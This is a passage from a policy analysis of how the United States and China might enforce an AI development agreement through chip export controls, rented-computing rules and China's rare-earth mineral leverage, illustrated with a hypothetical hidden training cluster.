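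The presidents met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said afterwards that both had agreed to keep humans involved in any major military operation that uses AI (The Straits Times, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). The Chinese news agency Xinhua was vaguer, reporting that Xi had urged the two countries to ensure that AI "remains under human control" (quoted in Rediff, *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations*, 2026). Neither government has explained how the understanding will work (Udinmwen, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, 2026). A state accused of breaking it could therefore dispute what it had promised.

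None of these arrangements limits training, chips or research, so there is nothing yet for either side to enforce on frontier AI.

### What officials and companies want

Bessent said that competition with China would not affect the understanding on military AI. He also said that American AI companies must keep their lead, as the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models. After the September summit, Trump said the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes" and that China wanted to stop American progress because China was at least a year behind (CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*). In Shenzhen, he told other leaders that the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of AI (Hürriyet Daily News' *US opposes globalist regulation of AI* (2026)).

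David Sacks, then the White House adviser on AI, defended limited chip sales to China in 2025 by arguing that they would keep the Chinese chipmaker Huawei from having the market to itself. That aim has mostly failed, since Chinese companies were ordering few of the permitted chips by late 2026.

Some American AI companies have asked for a slower pace. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, proposed three steps in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026). The first, which Anthropic has committed to, is placing outside evaluators inside AI companies. In the second, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress. In the third, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, "while taking seriously the challenges of verifying compliance".

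Amodei also wants tighter export controls to keep the democracies' lead as large as possible. China's foreign ministry dismissed the essay as fearmongering, and the state-run Global Times called it a Cold War playbook, according to The Brussels Times' *The seemingly irrelevant Xi-Trump summit points to an increasingly relevant N-2 problem* (2026). Their reaction is unsurprising, because the plan would have China slow down while its rivals restricted its chip supply.

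Trump fears that a slowdown would let China catch up, while the Chinese state newspaper Global Times fears that it would keep China behind. Which is right would depend on the terms, especially what happened to the chip controls.

### What the United States can withhold

The United States bars its best AI chips from China, but since January 2026 the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) has considered licences case by case for some less advanced ones, such as the Nvidia H200 (BIS's *News and Updates*, 2026). By May the United States had cleared about ten Chinese companies to buy up to 75,000 H200s each, but none had shipped, and the Chinese government was steering buyers towards domestic chips (Tech Trenches' *Why the US Wants an AI Deal With China*). In November Bessent spoke of a "paucity of orders", so threatening to stop these sales would achieve little.

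If all 750,000 chips had arrived, they could have completed the hidden cluster's 10<sup>27</sup> FLOP run in about 39 days, since an H200 calculates about as fast as an H100. Selling chips gives the United States future sales to withhold, but it also shortens China's breakout time, and the United States can't recall chips it has already delivered.

Chipmaking equipment is harder to replace. In August 2025, BIS said that it would not license foreign companies to expand or upgrade their chip factories in China. Some equipment gets past these controls, though. The American company Applied Materials sent about $126 million of equipment through South Korea to a blacklisted Chinese company in 2021 and 2022. BIS fined it twice that amount, but only in February 2026.

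In November 2026 the United States extended its controls to computing power that Chinese companies rent abroad. Exporters now need a licence to send advanced chips to any data centre that will give Chinese companies access to computing power above a set limit (The National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026)). The limit equals about 750 H100s, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). At the speed assumed in the hidden-cluster case, 750 chips would take more than ten years to reach the cap of 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP. Data centres that already serve Chinese companies above the limit have until mid-February 2027 to obtain a licence.

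The rule could matter a great deal if the United States enforces it. Before it came out, the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, forecast that by the end of 2027 China would get nearly a third of its advanced computing power by renting it abroad and another 7% from smuggled chips, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs force Xi Jinping to weigh response before Trump summit* (2026).

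The United States can also blacklist individual companies, so that nobody may sell them controlled goods without a licence. It has threatened sanctions over distillation, which means copying a model's abilities by training another model on its outputs. China promised "all necessary measures" in reply, and the White House has also considered banning Chinese open-source models, Semafor reports.

### What China can withhold

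China's strongest leverage is in minerals. It controls 91% of rare-earth refining and 94% of magnet production, according to Freedom Bunker's *Beijing Halts Critical Minerals Ban To Avoid US Escalation* (2026). The Straits Times' *China extends pause on US minerals ban to maintain truce* (2026) cites US government estimates that China accounted for 99% of the world's newly produced gallium, about 80% of its natural graphite and 36% of its mined antimony in 2025. Chipmakers use gallium in some specialised chips, and arms manufacturers need several of these materials.

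Chinese factories also make many data-centre components, such as optical links, batteries and electrical transformers. China could delay new American data centres by withholding them, but American companies could buy most of these parts elsewhere at a higher price. This would probably have a smaller and less certain effect than a mineral ban.

China can close its market too, though it has mostly done so already for AI chips. Nvidia's chief executive said in October 2025 that the company's share of China's advanced-chip market had fallen from about 95% to effectively zero. China could still cancel farm purchases, such as the 25 million tonnes of American soybeans a year that it agreed to buy through 2028 under the 2025 truce. It has also begun to penalise American companies for obeying American law, as the political scientist Evan Medeiros discussed in the Trivium China Podcast episode *Nobody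 Knows Where the Line Is, and That's the Problem*.

In October 2026 China proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies. The controls would do little to hold back the United States, which leads in most of those technologies, but they could hurt other countries that use Chinese AI.

### How rare earths led to a truce

In December 2024 China banned exports of gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States, apparently in retaliation for American chip controls. In April 2025, after Trump announced sweeping tariffs, it placed export controls on seven rare-earth elements, according to VOA's *China extends suspension period for its ban on export of critical minerals* (2026). A truce reached in Geneva that May lowered the tariffs but did not end the dispute over technology.

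On 29 September 2025, the US Bureau of Industry and Security extended its blacklists to companies at least half-owned by those already listed. Ten days later, China announced much broader rare-earth controls. On 30 October, Trump and Xi met in Busan, South Korea, and agreed to suspend both measures for a year. The United States also cut one set of tariffs by ten percentage points, and China promised general export licences for rare earths and several other minerals (Fox Business' *White House unveils details of 'historic' trade agreement with China*).

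China's mineral controls seem to have worked only in part. Many observers concluded that they had worked, and GZERO Media's *The Trump-Xi summit can't escape the fallout of Nvidia's spygate* says that China's retaliation was effective and that Trump backed down. That is fair for the blacklist rule, which the United States deferred within about a month of issuing it. But the older chip controls remained, and China still faced higher tariffs than when Trump took office, as Josh Lipsky noted in *Experts react*, a collection of comments on the truce (Lipsky, Kroenig and colleagues). China also had reasons to settle, because American tariffs had at one point come close to a trade embargo.

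The speed is encouraging for an AI agreement. If the injured state acted on day 90 and the dispute followed the same timetable, the accused would retaliate on day 100 and the two would settle on day 121, by which time the hidden cluster would have completed about 4.2×10<sup>26</sup> FLOP. But training a model is harder to undo than the measures of 2025, which officials could reverse by issuing a notice, leaving both sides roughly where they had been.

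The truce also rested on an unwritten bargain that the United States would hold off new technology restrictions and China would keep exporting minerals. By November 2026 each side thought the other was not keeping the bargain. American officials complained that shipments of magnets were too small and too slow. China's commerce ministry said that the rule on rented computing went against what the two leaders had agreed, and threatened countermeasures if the United States persisted (The Straits Times' *China warns US of retaliation over new AI chip restrictions*).

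A week later, China instead extended the suspension of its ban on gallium, germanium and antimony until 27 January 2027. A researcher at a Chinese government institute presented this as goodwill in Global Times' *China extends suspension of dual-use item export control on strategic metals* (2026). It may also have been caution, because restoring the rare-earth controls would have ended the truce. Either way, China believed the United States had broken an understanding but chose not to retaliate because it had too much to lose. A state that found a hidden computing cluster might hold back for the same reason, and the violator might expect it to.

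### How long will the leverage last?

Both governments are trying to depend less on each other. Bessent thinks Chinese chipmakers are "probably many years behind". American Compass's *Protecting American AI Dominance from China's Globalization Playbook*, which argues for banning all sales of advanced chips and chipmaking equipment to China, puts the gap at one generation or more. But each new restriction gives Chinese customers another reason to buy from domestic suppliers. The day after the November rule came out, shares in SMIC, China's largest chipmaker, rose by as much as 9%.

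American mineral supply has been slow to recover. *China suspends ban on rare earth exports to the U.S* (Tom's Hardware, November 2025) reported that no Western project was likely to reach large scale within 12 months. A year later, Trump said that the United States would catch up with China in rare earths within ten months, which looks very optimistic given China's share of refining. Even if he were right, ten months is longer than the 200 days left in the hidden cluster's run after its discovery, so China would keep most of its mineral leverage throughout the case.

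Commonplace's *Beijing Summit Preview Edition* defends the truce as a way to gain time to rebuild American supply. That is a sensible policy for the United States, but it would weaken an AI agreement that relied on mutual dependence for enforcement. In the one-time model used earlier, with a 90% chance of detection and a 90% chance of a response, the violator had to lose about 79 from the response for it to deter cheating. Suppose a target with no other supplier would lose 100 from an embargo. Once the target can replace a little over a fifth of that loss, the embargo no longer deters cheating.

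Economic power also depends on a government's willingness to use it. In an interview in *Macartney to Mar-a-Lago* (Schneider and Chow, 2026), former American official Julian Gewirtz argued that political will and staying power matter as much as who controls which choke points. Threats can also become less effective when repeated. In 2025, a contributor to ChinaFile's *Chips and Soybeans* warned that the United States was losing credibility by repeatedly pausing its tariffs for 90 days.

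### Throttling trade to get a deal

*How to Make an AI Deal With China* (2026), by the law professor Peter Salib and the philosopher Simon Goldstein, proposes using trade to secure the initial agreement. They argue that China will not accept a deal to pace AI that leaves it permanently in second place, so the United States should be ready to threaten to throttle trade to bring about a mutual deal.

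A threat to throttle trade could persuade a state to sign an AI agreement. Suppose the state gains 100 a year from open trade with its rival, would gain only 60 if the rival throttled that trade, and would gain another 30 from unrestricted AI development. Without the threat, the state gets 130 by refusing the deal and 100 by signing, so it refuses. If the rival would throttle trade in response, the state gets only 90 by refusing, so it signs.

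The same threat could help enforce the agreement afterwards, but enforcement is harder. A state that refuses to sign does so openly and loses trade at once, while a state that signs and then cheats in secret gets 130 a year until the other side finds out and responds. If that takes a year, the violator gains 30 compared with complying, then loses 10 in each year of throttling. The injured state would have to throttle trade for more than three years to make the violation unprofitable, even if the violator did not discount the future.

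A country that cut economic ties to punish a violation would also hurt itself. In *How To Manage Tech Competition with China*, Michael McFaul estimates that a sharp break with China's economy would cost the United States more than $1 trillion in sales over ten years. A government might bear that cost for a few months to win a historic agreement. Bearing it for years to punish a violation that had already succeeded would be much harder, as Iklé warned in 1961.

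Using pressure to get an agreement could also make it harder to enforce. The Vienna Convention voids treaties obtained by the unlawful threat or use of force, but not those obtained by economic threats, so a deal that China signed under the threat of throttling would probably be valid. But if the terms favoured the United States, China would have more reason to cheat, and Fearon's argument about unequal terms suggests that the United States would have to detect and respond to cheating faster. The same would apply in reverse if China used minerals to force a deal on the United States.

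### A penalty already in use

A threat of trade restrictions works only if the violator has trade to lose. In the example above, suppose the two states already restrict trade so much, for reasons unrelated to AI agreements, that it is worth less than 100 to a state that complies:

| Yearly value of trade under compliance | Total from complying | Total from cheating after discovery | Does the threat deter open cheating? |
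|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 100 | 90 | Yes |
| 95 | 95 | 90 | Yes, but by less |
| 80 | 80 | 90 | No |

The United States is closer to the last row than China is, because it already withholds its best chips, restricts chipmaking equipment and now limits rented computing. American tariffs would also put less pressure on China than they once did, because China's share of American imports has fallen to 7.5%. China, by contrast, has suspended two of its strongest measures, the export ban on gallium and related minerals and the broader rare-earth controls. Both suspensions expire in January 2027, so the measures would return if China took no action.

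However, China also relies on the same minerals to respond to tariffs, blacklists and disputes over Taiwan. If it restored the ban in January because of a new American tariff, it would have little left to use in response to a secret training run in March.

Export controls already in force can still make cheating harder. The United States cannot punish a violation by refusing to sell chips it already withholds, but the fewer chips China has, the slower a forbidden training run would be. The United States can therefore use export controls all the time to limit what China can do, or hold them back as a penalty. American officials have mostly chosen to use them all the time. Holding them back would require selling China something valuable now so that the United States could stop selling it later.

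AI Frontiers' *The Right Way to Sell Chips to China* suggests a middle option, in which the United States would sell chips but keep a fixed advantage in computing power. An AI agreement could combine this with the staged sales described earlier. But Goldstein and Salib expect China to refuse permanent second place, and a fixed American advantage is close to that.

Another option would be for the two governments to agree on a list of important goods that neither would restrict except in response to a violation of the AI agreement. The United States might list certain chips and China might list civilian magnets. This list would be separate from the work of the Board of Trade, which the two governments created in 2026 to manage trade in non-sensitive goods, partly by identifying products they would keep trading even when relations were bad (The Wire China's *Trump’s Board of Trade Move Signals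 the U.S. has Given Up* (2026)).

Keeping to such a list would be difficult. The November rule came out days after a scandal at Nvidia over alleged chip smuggling and spying, and GZERO Media thinks the rule was partly meant to calm the public. A future president in the same position would face pressure to restrict the listed chips too. *How the US and China Can Cooperate to Reduce Urgent AI Risks* (MacCarthy and Schonander, 2026) favors keeping AI safety talks separate from export controls. This would protect the talks from trade disputes, but it would also remove the most obvious means of enforcing anything they produced.

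### If China is the violator

Suppose the hidden cluster of 100,000 H100-equivalents is in China, and the United States finds it on day 90. Within days, the American government could stop all remaining chip sales, refuse every licence for rented computing, blacklist the companies involved and their subsidiaries, and raise tariffs.

In the short term, these controls would mainly limit how many other chips China could add to the run. They would not switch off the cluster. If China added a million declared chips on day 90, the run would finish on day 108. If a third of those chips were in foreign data centres and the United States had them cut off, the run would finish only eight days later, on day 116. If the November rule is already working by then, those chips will not be available to cut off. The controls could delay China's next, larger run by years.

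The United States would have useful partners. After the November rule, some South Korean and Taiwanese chipmakers suspended certain shipments to Chinese customers, according to BOL News' *China extends key mineral export relief in U.S. trade dispute*. They did this mainly because their business depends on American technology and customers, even though no one had found that China had broken an agreement. Dutch and Japanese equipment makers would also be important. McFaul doubts that developing countries would join an economic bloc against China, because they rely on its goods and investment. Few of them, however, supply anything the cluster needs.

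China could retaliate by letting its suspended mineral controls take effect again, and it could aim them at America's partners too. Other governments would notice that Japan was already under Chinese rare-earth restrictions in November 2026. China might also deny the violation and describe the American measures as another attempt to hold back its technology. Its foreign ministry called the November rule a "typical act of economic coercion", according to Global Times' *Chinese FM slams new US rule curbing China’s access to AI chips*. Third countries that had heard this complaint for years would struggle to tell a penalty for cheating from ordinary American policy.

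### If the United States is the violator

Now suppose the cluster is in the United States and China finds it. China could restore its mineral bans within days, cancel purchases of American farm goods and investigate American companies. A mineral ban would hurt American manufacturers and arms makers, and might persuade the US government to stop the training run. But it would not slow the run, because American data centres would already hold all the chips needed for it.

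China would also do less damage to the next American training run. It cannot cut the United States off from advanced chips, because these come mostly from Taiwan and from suppliers in countries friendly to the United States, but it could make new data centres more expensive and slower to build. If the American government expected a decisive lead in AI, it might accept the added expense and delay for a year or two.

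Few states would willingly join China in punishing an American violation. The governments whose companies make chips and chipmaking machines depend on the United States for security, and those companies follow American export rules. China could threaten them with mineral shortages, as it has done with Japan, but this might push them closer to the United States. It could also take its evidence to the World AI Cooperation Organization, an intergovernmental body founded in July 2026 with Chinese backing. That might win China sympathy but probably wouldn't lead to sanctions.

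The United States could respond with more blacklisting, higher tariffs and financial sanctions that China has no equal means of imposing. The United States has fewer technology controls left to add because it has already imposed so many. This gives China a little protection, since the United States can't threaten to cut off technology that China has already lost access to.

| | China as violator | United States as violator |
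|---|---|---|
| Injured state's main response | Refuse chips, equipment and rented computing | Restore mineral bans and rare-earth controls |
| Effect on the current run | Small | Almost none |
| Effect on the next run | Possibly years of delay | Slower and more expensive construction |
| Likely partners | Taiwan, South Korea, Japan, the Netherlands | Few, and mostly under pressure |
| Accused state's retaliation | Mineral bans, including against America's partners | Blacklists, tariffs and financial sanctions |

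The United States is therefore better able to hold back a Chinese violator, while China would have to rely almost entirely on making the American government change its mind. China would also start any race from behind, so before signing it would have good reason to insist on other guarantees, such as inspections or chips that need both governments' permission to run.

The two countries also differ in how easily they can end a penalty. China's commerce ministry can suspend a ban with a single notice. In the United States, Congress may write new chip controls into law, and the Democrats who take control in January 2027 want the government to be stricter, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row*. Controls written into law are a more credible penalty because a president cannot trade them away. For the same reason, China would doubt any president's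 promise to lift them in return for switching off the cluster and deleting the model.

### The case against a deal and the case for one

The sceptics' best argument is that a deal would be hard to enforce with any amount of trade pressure if either side expected to outgrow it in two years. The Brussels Times points out that China has been narrowing the gap in AI models and is adding electricity supply much faster than the United States, which faces growing opposition to data centres. Agreeing to slow down now would limit China just as these advantages began to matter. American leaders have the opposite reason to refuse, since they believe they are ahead and expect to stay there.

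China also has a historical reason for suspicion. In Townhall's *Trump Has the Cards for an AI Deal With China*, an American supporter of a deal recalls telling a counterpart in Beijing how the United States and the Soviet Union slowly built nuclear cooperation. The counterpart replied that this "did not end well for the Soviet Union". Lewis, Rostoum and colleagues (2026), writing in *AI Safety* before the September summit, expected little agreement, and so far they have been right about limits on development.

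Supporters of a slowdown answer that the United States has more time to respond to a violation than many people think. *Fear of China's AI Is the New Missile Gap* (Vagle 2026) argues that people who fear China would win the race if American companies slowed down overestimate what China can do. The title refers to a supposed Soviet lead in missiles around 1960 that did not exist. If Vagle is right, the United States could discover a Chinese violation fairly late and still recover. That would make an agreement safer for the United States, but it would not reassure China about American cheating.

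Supporters can also note that the two governments share some fears. Bessent has said both leaders should address the risks of runaway AI and the use of AI as a weapon, and Xi has called for keeping AI under human control. Each side would be less tempted to cheat on an agreement aimed at those dangers than on one that decided who led in AI. In *The Narrow Path to a Trump-Xi AI Deal*, Campbell (2026) thought a sweeping agreement to slow AI was unlikely but saw an opening for narrower cooperation on the most dangerous risks.

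MacCarthy and Schonander propose starting with exchanges on testing and on reducing risks, without binding commitments. These would need almost no enforcement, because neither government would be giving anything up. If American and Chinese experts used them to agree on how to test a model or count the computation behind it, a government later accused of breaking a binding limit would find it harder to claim it had misunderstood the rules.
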